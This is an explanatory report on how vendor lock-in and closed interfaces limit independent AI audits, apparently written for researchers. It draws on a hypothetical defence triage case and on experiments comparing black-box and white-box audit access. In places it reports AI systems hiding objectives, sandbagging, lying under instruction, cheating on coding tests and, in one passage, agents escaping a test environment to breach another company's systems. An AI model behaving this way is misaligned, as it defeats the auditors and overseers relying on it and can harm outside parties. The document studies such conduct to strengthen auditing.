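# Vendor lock-in and proprietary interfaces as barriers to independent AI auditing

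## What an outside auditor needs and how a closed interface can withhold it

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI system against criteria set in advance, such as a law, a safety standard or the supplier's own claims. Governments, and especially armed forces, increasingly run AI systems that they neither built nor own. A company holds the model, the surrounding software and the documentation for both. Outside auditors have to test such a system through an interface, a defined point where systems, components or users exchange data and commands. The interface is often proprietary, meaning that a vendor controls its specification or use through secrecy, licensing or technical restrictions. The customer may also face vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier costs so much that the customer stays even when another would serve it better. How far these two conditions keep auditors out depends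 on who can grant or refuse access.

### The parties and their tests

In a hypothetical case, a defence agency that receives several thousand documents a day buys a triage assistant that puts the urgent ones first. The seller is an integrator, a firm that assembles software from other firms' parts. The integrator wrote the instructions and filters, connected the agency's document store, and rents the language model from its developer, the company that trained it. The model runs on a cloud host's machines. Members of parliament then hear that reports translated from certain languages are ranked at the bottom, and a committee asks a university laboratory, the auditor, to find out whether this is true.

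Typically, nobody in such a chain can see all the components and how they interact (Neumann and Singh, 2026, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*). Researchers call this limit the "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as a firm having little sight of the chain beyond the companies it has contracts with. Firms lack information partly because they are far apart in the chain and partly because suppliers choose to withhold it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason why suppliers keep knowledge of risks from the organisation that has to manage them.

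The developer and the agency will both have tested the assistant before the laboratory arrives. The developer tested its model before release, with full access to the internals but no knowledge of this agency's documents. The agency ran acceptance tests on its own documents, without access to the internals. Who does the testing varies a good deal. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 interviews and found that British national security organisations do most of their testing in-house, whereas the police had the National Physical Laboratory test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias.

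An independent audit is an evaluation by a party that neither supplies nor operates the system and is free to report what it finds. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments from access for independent evaluators, and a state that secures access for itself does not automatically secure it for those evaluators. Who pays the auditor also matters. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call an auditor "external" if the audited organisation hires it, and reserve "third-party" for regulators, journalists, non-profits and others it did not hire.

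The laboratory needs more than the freedom to publish. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, add two conditions: evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. They also separate authority over a test's design from authority over the computers, money and model access needed to run it. In a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers built new test tasks on fraud and phishing, but no document shows them running a model. Across twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This result follows partly from the scoring, because the definition of independence already includes whether evaluators can work without risking their infrastructure. The distinction is still useful because the laboratory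 may write an excellent test and need permission to run it.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels using terms from software security. Three other technical terms come up throughout: weights, the numbers in a model set by training; activations, the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer; and fine-tuning, further training on new examples.

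| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more | Run test sets, write attacks by hand, search for harmful inputs by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output | Use those probabilities to steer the search for failures |
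| White-box | Weights and activations, with the ability to fine-tune | Compute attacks directly from the model, trace the mechanism behind a behaviour, bring out dormant capabilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, logs, internal test results | Trace a fault to data or method, check the supplier's claims, aim tests better |

White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate from all three, so an auditor could read a supplier's whole test archive without being able to query the model.

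The labels in the table are not fully settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) classifies a view of the model's written reasoning as grey-box access and custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) allows written reasoning under black-box access and puts fine-tuning under white-box. A contract that promised "grey-box access" without listing what it included would leave room for dispute over what the auditor should get.

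Cen and Alur say auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the actual model in use. Training data cannot provide this evidence, since the same data can produce many models that behave differently. They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot test every possible input, so they miss rare failures. They also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer who knows the test can correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

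The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, as Cen and Alur accept that black-box access will not always be enough. The two papers differ on how far to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur treat black-box results as faithful to how a system behaves in practice, which seems right only if the auditor queries the system in actual use and the supplier cannot recognise the test. In the triage case, a good black-box test could establish that translated reports are ranked lower, but probably not whether the model, the integrator's instructions or a filter is responsible.

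Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model from information about it and time to evaluate it. They propose three levels: AL1 (black-box access with minimal information), AL2 (grey-box access with substantial information) and AL3 (white-box access with comprehensive information). Time can be more limited than access or information. The private evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

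### How lock-in builds up

Lock-in in machine learning grows out of ordinary engineering work. Customers usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Their programmers write code for one vendor's API and convert documents and labels into that vendor's storage format. If they fine-tune a model on the vendor's platform, it may run properly only there, because it depends on that training environment or on the vendor's chips and optimisation libraries. Customers also build a toolchain for testing, deployment and monitoring around this setup, and their staff know only that toolchain.

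Bright, Emeny and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Vendor Lock-In in AI Procurement*, call these platform, data, model and expertise lock-in. They add a softer kind, in which users learn a model's quirks and how far to trust it, and that trust does not carry over to a replacement. Lock-in is worse in defence, where secrecy limits how far an agency can try out alternatives, and purchases that take two to five years commit it to a vendor while the technology changes within months. Several of the authors work for a contractor and one for a US Navy centre, so the paper is more a practitioners' account than a measurement. It does fit a 2016 survey they cite of 114 cloud customers, in which lock-in got worse as organisations moved work from their own machines to the cloud.

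Switching integrators may not help much. In *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement*, Eyre described a US federal market in early 2024 where many contractors sold AI services but Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the underlying cloud computing. Cloud companies also commonly charge egress fees, which make switching to a competitor more expensive.

### Four ways to stop an audit

Sometimes an auditor has no way to connect a test to the system. The triage assistant may be available only on the agency's screens, on a network with no outside link, and a laboratory cannot type in ten thousand test documents by hand. Where an API exists, it may return a ranking but no probabilities, which rules out grey-box methods even if the contract permits them. Integrators can face the same technical barrier. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers firms that must explain their product's predictions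 but cannot probe the rented model as they would their own. They have to build on explanations from the companies upstream, which reduces accuracy. If the model's owner is willing, engineers can remove much of the barrier. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like through a special interface but cannot copy the weights.

Even with a working connection, the laboratory may not be allowed to use it. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Trade secrecy also protects much of the other information an auditor needs. Cen and Alur point to California's privacy act, whose section on risk assessments does not require a business "to divulge trade secrets". The government's technical data rights are its legal rights to use and share design, interface and maintenance information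 about what it buys, but they may not cover an outside laboratory. Companies have reasons for caution. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), outsiders can use API access alone to reverse-engineer features of a model, extract training data or train a rival model on its answers.

Goyal and colleagues also describe an investigation that depended on the developer's cooperation. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices carrying out the only external investigation. They could investigate only seven questions set in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

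Lock-in may limit auditing by weakening the customer's bargaining position. Brundage and colleagues report that developers still decide who outside the company can access the most capable models, almost always under confidential, individually negotiated contracts. A customer could negotiate access for an auditor much as it negotiates price, but it has less leverage if it cannot credibly threaten to leave. This link between switching costs and refused audits is an inference from how bargaining works in general. Governments also have powers that ordinary customers lack, including legislation, so the economic barrier is probably weaker for a large state than for a small agency.

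In defence and security, the customer itself may restrict outside access, even when the vendor cooperates fully. Karner and colleagues found that confidential data limits outside partners to people with security clearances or to List X contractors, firms that the British government has approved to hold classified material. Police forces cannot describe their needs to the whole market, so they return to the same few vetted companies. One interviewee thought a process in which all development happened "outside of Crown control" would be neither desirable nor trustworthy.

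### Replacing a vendor and examining its system

Portability, the ability to replace a vendor, does not guarantee auditability, the ability to examine the vendor's system.

Suppose the integrator puts an adapter, a layer of code that translates different vendors' APIs into one common format, between the triage assistant and the rented model. Bright and colleagues recommend this. The Pentagon's modular open systems approach (MOSA), a policy of building systems from separable modules joined by openly specified interfaces, also aims to make it easier to switch vendors. The agency could then exchange one model for another easily, but both would remain as closed as before. The adapter would help the laboratory somewhat, because it offers a place to attach a test and a way to compare two models on the same documents. Bright and colleagues also cite Pentagon experiments as proof that independence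 from vendors is achievable. However, they describe a data-integration layer that works across different vendors' systems, and an auditor would learn nothing from it about how any model reaches its answers.

In telecommunications, by contrast, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened a centre in Banbury in 2010, under arrangements with the British government, to examine the security of its own products in UK networks. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months to obtain. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the centre produced 30 reports in 2020 with a staff of 39, and its work showed no overall improvement that year in Huawei's software towards the quality that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expected.

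Huawei was still hard to replace. When the government banned the company from 5G networks in 2020, BT and Vodafone said they would need at least five years to remove its equipment, and a minister warned of costs of up to £2 billion (ITPro, *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*). In 2022, the UK government ordered 35 operators to finish removing it by the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*). The centre is an imperfect model for independent audits because it belonged to a Huawei subsidiary. The board was satisfied with the centre's operational independence, but complained that a contractual matter had in practice limited the government's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed.

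### Who can refuse the laboratory

The university laboratory asks to query the triage assistant as deployed, see its logs, confirm which version of the model is running, and inspect the model.

The agency can refuse the queries because it controls the network and the documents on it. The integrator can refuse if its licence limits use to agency staff. The developer or the cloud host can refuse less openly, by blocking an account whose requests look like an attack. The laboratory might then rent the same model directly from the developer, but it would be testing a different system, one without the integrator's filters and instructions. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that every organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt, a standing instruction that shapes the model's answers, and that deployers and users often won't know about the prompts others have added.

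No single party can hand over all the logs. The agency has records of what its staff opened and when, and may classify them. The integrator has the filter settings and the text it sent to the model, and the host and the developer may each have records of the calls. Any of them can refuse to release its records, and the agency may never have seen the integrator's. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* warns that suppliers may be reluctant to share all relevant information even with the government customer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes shared identifiers and event formats so that organisations can piece together who changed what on which model version, within the limits of contract and privacy, but this works only if they all adopt the format before an incident.

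Confirming the model's version may be the hardest request to satisfy. The agency can only repeat what the integrator told it, and the integrator can only repeat what the developer told it. Whoever serves the model, whether the developer or the host, can refuse to say or can give an answer nobody else can check. Brundage and colleagues report that overloaded providers sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed model without notice, and that outsiders have limited means of detecting it. Huawei's examiners faced a similar problem even though they held the source code. According to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*, the National Cyber Security Centre still wanted them to show routinely that the software installed in British networks matched what that code would produce.

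The developer decides whether to allow inspection of the model. The agency has no contract with the developer and cannot compel it, unless a flow-down clause, a term that a prime contractor must impose on its own suppliers, extends to the developer. If the integrator had built on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and inspect, the developer could not refuse. The integrator could still withhold any version it had fine-tuned, and Neumann and Singh point out that the software around an open model can stay opaque. The laboratory would also need the integrator or the host to show that the downloaded copy is the same model that ranks the agency's documents.

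## Experiments on how access changes what an audit can find

Casper and colleagues disagreed with Cen and Alur in 2024 over how much an auditor can find with black-box access. Both sides relied on principle and other people's results, and neither measured what an auditor gains from one more layer of the model or another thousand queries. Several groups have since measured this in experiments. The gain depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for, and for some questions it is very small.

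### The 2024 dispute

Much of the case for white-box access concerned attacks, which are inputs designed to make a system fail. An auditor who holds the weights can compute gradients, which show how to change an input to push the output towards a failure. Casper and colleagues pointed out that researchers had developed several of the best attacks on closed models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, by computing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

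Casper and colleagues also thought that examining a model's internals could help show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Black-box testing may turn up examples of pandering, but finding none proves little. If no classifier could work out a user's politics from the model's activations, the auditor would have better evidence that the model does not pander. They admitted that such methods were imperfect and still under development.

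They worried partly that regulators would accept black-box audits as the norm, since every publicly known outside audit of a leading model as of January 2024 had been black-box. A weak audit can do harm if it leads people to trust a system more than they should.

Cen and Alur saw four advantages in black-box access. First, the vendor reveals little about its system. Second, the auditor can test situations that have not yet arisen. Third, the same test works on different systems and still works after a developer rebuilds the model. Fourth, the auditor can run thousands of test cases on an AI system, whereas auditing human recruiters would take a great deal of their time, and they could disguise their preferences.

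They accepted that auditors cannot learn anything about a developer's intentions or working practices from outputs. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emotional reaction five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted emotional content. An auditor who could read the formula might have asked the company to justify it.

Cen and Alur proposed deciding how much access an auditor needs beyond queries by treating the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption (for example, that the system treats two groups alike), sets a tolerable false-alarm rate, and works out what evidence would overturn the presumption. How much access the auditor needs then becomes partly a statistical question, which an experiment can help answer.

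### An experiment with three resources

Goyal and colleagues, one of whom is Cen, published such an experiment in November 2026. They varied the auditor's access to the model together with two other resources: data, meaning the number of queries or example conversations, and computing power. The auditor in their study was a probe, a small neural network that they trained to carry out the audit, and they measured computing power by the number of parameters in it. Their framework has seven steps:

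1. Choose what to audit for, such as a gap in outcomes between two groups.
2. Choose a measure of how well the auditor does.
3. Design a probe that turns whatever the auditor can get from the model into a verdict or an estimate.
4. List the resources, and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and score a probe for every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
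7. Draw curves that connect the combinations with equal scores.

The curves show whether one resource can replace another. If few queries with deep access and many queries with shallow access lie on the same curve, an auditor without deep access can make up for it by running more queries. The scores are lower limits, since a better method might score higher with the same resources. Only a researcher who already has full access and knows the right answers can draw the curves, so Goyal and colleagues offer them as a guide for people who write audit rules.

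They used two kinds of score. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the auditor's mistakes, whether the estimates are too high or too low. If the true gaps in two systems are 10 and 20 percentage points and the auditor estimates 13 and 15, the mistakes are 3 and 5 points and the MAE is 4 points, or 0.04.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits tasks where the auditor must distinguish two kinds of answer, such as lies and honest replies. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not set the threshold for calling a reply a lie, so a probe with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms where lies are rare.

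### Gaps between groups

For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. They rewarded or penalised unequal treatment during training, so that the classifiers ended up with a wide range of gaps. The quantity to estimate was the demographic parity gap:

Δ = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

The probe received 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's answers. At higher access levels it also received the raw score behind each answer, and then the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output.

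More access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. These results are expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) audited language models in four simulated settings: criminal trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The usual black-box test swaps explicit words, such as "he" for "she", and checks whether the decision changes. A model may pass this test and still infer gender from an occupation or phrasing. The researchers therefore found the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to gender, removed explicit mentions of gender from the test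 cases, and shifted the activations along that direction in small steps. Decisions often changed substantially, even where the word-swapping test had shown little or no bias.

This doesn't contradict the fairness result, because Goyal and colleagues' classifiers took group membership as one of five numerical inputs, so the auditor always knew which group a case belonged to. Cyberey and colleagues studied a concept that can be spread across a whole text. Changing a model's activations may put it into states that no real applicant's file would produce, so a large shift does not by itself prove that real applicants are harmed. To check this, Cyberey and colleagues ran a different black-box test, which also found bias that the first had missed. White-box access may therefore have been most useful for showing that the first black-box test was poor.

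In the triage case, outputs are enough to show whether the assistant ranks translated reports lower. Access to the model's internals could help the laboratory determine whether the model reacts to the translation itself or to something correlated with it, such as the topics foreign-language sources cover, though carefully matched test documents might work just as well.

### What a query limit costs

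Since queries matter so much for measuring a gap, a cap on them can weaken an audit as much as a refusal to open the model. The size of the effect follows from ordinary sampling theory. Suppose the assistant marks about half of all reports as urgent, and the laboratory submits n translated reports and n reports written in English. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two rates is

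1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With both near 50%, 100 queries per group give a margin of about 14 percentage points, and 1,000 per group give about 4. A margin of one point would take some 19,000 per group.

Suppose the assistant really marks 50% of English reports urgent but only 45% of translated ones. With 100 queries per group, the laboratory would usually miss this difference. With 1,000 per group, it would still miss it about four times in ten, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 1,600 per group. Members of parliament asked about certain languages, so the laboratory might have to test five languages separately against one English group. That would take about 9,600 queries across the six groups, before any correction for making five comparisons.

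The laboratory could get the same precision from fewer queries by submitting each report twice, once in its original English and once after translation into another language and back, and counting how often the ranking changes. If it changes for one pair in ten, 100 pairs give a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, compared with 14 for the same number of unmatched queries. But the laboratory can do this only if it is allowed to write its own inputs, because records of past use will rarely contain matched pairs.

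New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules require enough historical data to give statistically significant results without specifying what would count. Auditors may use test data when there is too little historical data, but the rules don't specify how to create it, and in practice creating it requires query access to the tool.

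Extra queries can also replace some grey-box access. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) describes an audit that relies on the probabilities a model assigns to its words, which OpenAI and Google have offered through some of their APIs. If a vendor doesn't expose these probabilities, an auditor can in principle estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. But if a model would call a particular report urgent one time in ten, the auditor needs about 860 repeats to establish that rate to within two percentage points, whereas a single query that returned probabilities could give it directly. Repetition also won't work if the vendor has set the model to give the same answer every time.

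### Answers that belong to another question

Cen and Alur's trust in outputs depends on the developer being honest. In the second task of the November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues examined what happens when the developer cheats. They trained 1,500 more small classifiers and simulated a developer who, when asked about one case, returns the model's response to a different one. A lender, for example, could answer a question about a rejected applicant with the result for a similar applicant whom the model accepted. The simulated developer always substituted a close match that had received the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

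The probe could not detect the manipulation from the predictions alone. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes-or-no prediction contains no information about the case that produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer in between added almost nothing. With all of these, the average AUROC was about 0.69, which is well short of reliable, though that average includes probes that had only one query and did little better than guessing. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved detection only slightly.

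The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In another version of the experiment, Goyal and colleagues used the nearest case with the opposite answer, without matching its confidence. Such cases are close to the model's dividing line and have raw scores near zero, so an auditor with access to the raw score could detect the cheating almost perfectly.

The simulated developer handed over the real hidden layers for the substituted case, but a vendor that runs the interface could try to fake those too. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing an answer, because many layers would have to be consistent with one another. An auditor who holds the weights is less vulnerable to this because it can run the case itself, as long as the weights are those of the deployed model.

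Unlike the probe, the laboratory could also ask agency staff to submit the same documents through their ordinary accounts and compare the rankings with those from its audit account. Any difference would suggest that the vendor treats the auditor specially. This test requires the agency's cooperation but no access to the model's internals. It would not detect a vendor that misreports to everyone.

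### Lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with between 24 and 72 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and false replies. In the training portion, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

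The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probe.

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

On average, having more transcripts did not make up for lacking access to hidden layers. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. The 0.90 is a high estimate for black-box auditing because it includes word probabilities. An auditor with only the reply text scored 0.86.

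The results behind these averages differed widely between models. On Mistral, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities (0.88) beat 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.85), so more data made up for less access. On Gemma, the two scored the same. On Qwen, they scored 0.88 and 0.98, and no amount of data in the experiment closed the gap. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another. The study may also understate the benefit of more data, because the largest sets mostly added conversations about statements that the smaller sets already covered.

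Nearly all the benefit of access came from the layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. This could matter in a negotiation, because a vendor that won't open the whole model might agree to expose one layer. However, the layer nearest the input was useful for catching manipulated answers, so the right layer depends on the audit. Casper and colleagues also warn that some combinations of internal values could let an outsider reconstruct a model's weights, and suggest a procedure for developers to object to particular requests.

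The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. Goyal and colleagues tested them on models that denied knowing an answer, picked a wrong option when a user stated a harmful purpose, or described their own character falsely. With full access and the maximum data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For wrong options it was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than chance. More access still often helped. On Qwen, for instance, it raised the score for denied knowledge from 0.63 with the text alone to 0.87 with every layer. But once the probes had access to hidden layers, training them on more transcripts of the original kind of lie slightly lowered their average score on the new kinds, perhaps because they overfitted to the original kind.

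The high scores also call for caution because the researchers obtained the hidden layers by replaying each conversation through the model with its secret instruction included. The activations may therefore contain traces of the instruction to deceive, which the text-only probe could not pick up. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learned to recognise the instruction. If so, some of the apparent advantage of white-box access comes from the test's design, and an auditor could not count on it with a model that misleads people without being told to.

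### Searching for a fault nobody has described

In all three tasks the auditor knew what to look for, but auditors often don't. Auditing games test this situation by having one team plant a fault in a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process at the expense of what its trainers wanted, and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that had only an API failed.

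This is the most direct comparison of human auditors with different access, and it supports Casper and colleagues' argument. But it involved only one model and one API-only team, which might have failed for other reasons. The successful auditors also had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of white-box access from that of outside-the-box access.

Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, designed an experiment that is easier to repeat. They made 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for one country's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. They had an AI agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, question each model with one of 13 sets of tools and submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and they counted the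 attempt as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 52% and 58%. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, and they controlled the raw text that went into the target. The agent could begin the target's answer for it, have it write the user's next message, or have it continue a plain passage of text. White-box tools raised average success from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four points on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess.

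One cause was that the agent often could not use what a tool found. In a model that cheated on coding tests, a white-box tool pointed to features associated with the format of programming problems, but the agent responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating. A more capable agent or an experienced person might have followed the clue, so the experiment probably understates what white-box tools can do. The tools are also improving. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a tool that describes a model's activations in plain language and that matched or beat the best black-box methods on two out of three tests in which a model was keeping a secret. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, this tool was among the stronger white-box options but did worse than the best black-box ones.

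Their result does not overturn that of the 2025 game, because none of the 13 sets of tools included the training data, which may have been what the successful human teams needed. It does show that "black-box" access varies widely. An ordinary chat window supports none of the three best tools, so two auditors who both nominally have black-box access may differ by more than 20 points in how often they find a planted fault. The inputs an interface accepts can matter as much as whether it reveals anything internal.

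Even skilled auditors with a lot of access can fail. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of auditors to identify which of five models were hiding some of their abilities. In the first round, the auditors could question the models and inspect their activations, and they classified one model correctly. In the second, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly. Training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart. The test was harsh, because the opposing team was trying to fool the auditors and had trained distracting quirks into several models. Like the lie-detection results on unfamiliar lies, it suggests that white-box access guarantees very little when auditors don't know what form the fault will take.

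### From the laboratory to a government contract

The systems in these experiments differ from those bought through procurement. In Goyal and colleagues' first two tasks, each classifier took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 parameters. The language models were of realistic size, but the researchers examined them one at a time, without any surrounding software. If the fault in the triage assistant lay in one of the integrator's filters, access to the model's hidden layers would not help the laboratory find it.

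The simulated auditors also had labelled data that real auditors lack. For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained their probe on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps they already knew. The laboratory has only one assistant and no such labels. It can still count outcomes, as in the calculation above, but to train a lie detector it would need many replies that it already knew to be honest or false. For some audits, such data may be harder to obtain than access to the model.

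Their finding that computing power mattered little for detecting lies is also narrow, because it refers to the size of a probe with at most 30,000 parameters. An auditor who wants an AI agent to hold thousands of conversations, or who wants to retrain the model, needs far more computing power. The auditor of a model on a classified network would have to do that work on machines inside the network. Storage could also be a problem. Goyal and colleagues saved roughly 70 gigabytes of hidden states for about 20,800 short conversations, and an agency would have to hold such files securely.

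No vendor took part in these experiments, which is their most important difference from a real procurement. The researchers could vary access and data independently. In a procurement, the laboratory's queries pass through the vendor's interface, so a company that refuses to open its model can usually limit the number of queries too. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor who cannot get model internals might bargain for more data or computing power instead. That works only if someone other than the vendor can guarantee the queries, or if the vendor would rather answer 10,000 queries than reveal one layer of its model. The vendor may well prefer to answer queries, since they expose less of its technology, but no experiment has tested this.

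Vendors' fear of leaks is easier to deal with. Two of the arrangements that Casper and colleagues describe could help. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them for the developer to run on the real one, or they could work at the developer's premises. The paper cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. But if tests of a government system were run at the developer's premises, the government agency's documents would have to go there, or the laboratory would have to manage without them.

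Despite these differences, the experiments give customers some reason to base the access they specify on the question the audit must answer, as Goyal and colleagues recommend. To find out whether the triage assistant ranks translated reports lower, the laboratory mainly needs to run several thousand of its own queries on the deployed assistant. To check that the answers are genuine, it needs either internal values or a second route to the system that the vendor cannot recognise. If the committee wants to look for faults that nobody has suspected yet, the results of the 2025 auditing game suggest that it should ask for the weights and the training data, though these may not be enough.

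## What outside evaluators report from testing closed models

People who test commercial models have to work through the interface and contract that the developer offers, whereas the experiments on audit access involved no vendors. Brundage and colleagues describe what testing commercial models was like at the end of 2025. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that do this testing, including Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models.

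### Faults that spoil a test

Most outside evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. The developer decides who gets deeper access or access before the public release. Test periods often last only days and rarely more than a few weeks. The developer can therefore influence a result before the test begins by choosing who carries it out and how long they have. Companies also often decline to rule out training on evaluators' questions. If a later model has trained on those questions, its score on them will partly reflect memorization.

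Evaluators also complain of "crushingly low" rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given time. If the vendor allowed 200 a day, the university laboratory would need 48 days to send the 9,600 queries for its comparison of five languages with English. In one week, it could send only about 230 queries per language, which would give a margin of error of 9 percentage points, so it would probably miss a five-point difference.

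Developers sometimes update a model in the middle of a test, or add a new reasoning setting that changes how it responds. If the laboratory submits its English reports on Monday and its translated ones on Thursday, and the developer updates the model on Wednesday, the effect of the update would look like bias against translations. The laboratory can protect the comparison by submitting all the reports in random order, but it still won't know which version of the model its result describes.

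An overloaded provider that sends some requests to a weaker model causes a different error. If the full model solves 60% of a set of tasks, the weaker model solves 30%, and a quarter of the requests go to the weaker model, the evaluator will measure 52.5%. This error matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where it makes the full model look safer than it is.

Some API faults appear only after a benchmark has been running for hours, and very large, slow models can make the connection time out. Long tasks are probably the most likely to fail this way. Evaluators who count interrupted tasks as failures understate the model's ability, while excluding those tasks leaves a sample of mostly short ones. Rerunning the whole benchmark may use up the rest of the test period.

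It is hard to know how common these problems are. Brundage and colleagues list them without saying how often each occurs, and where they lacked published sources they relied on their own experience. They also argue for more auditing, which would bring work to some of their employers. Evaluators have less reason to write about a test that ran smoothly, so complaints probably overstate the problem, but confidential contracts may hide some of the worst cases. Developers' own reports don't settle the matter, since some mention outside testers without naming them. Given this uncertainty, it helps that any paying customer can check at least one of the complaints.

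### Which model is answering

An audit of a named model is of little use if the API serves a different one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) describe a statistical test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted reference copy, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model.

To compare two answers, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same token (a word or part of a word). The distance between the API and the reference is then

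D = (average matches between two reference answers) + (average matches between two API answers) − 2 × (average matches between a reference answer and an API answer)

If two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and one of each at 9, then the distance D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. If the API serves the reference model, the three averages should be about equal, so D should be near zero. To see whether chance could explain a distance of 8, the auditor can pool all the answers, shuffle them into two groups many times, and count how often the groups are at least that far apart.

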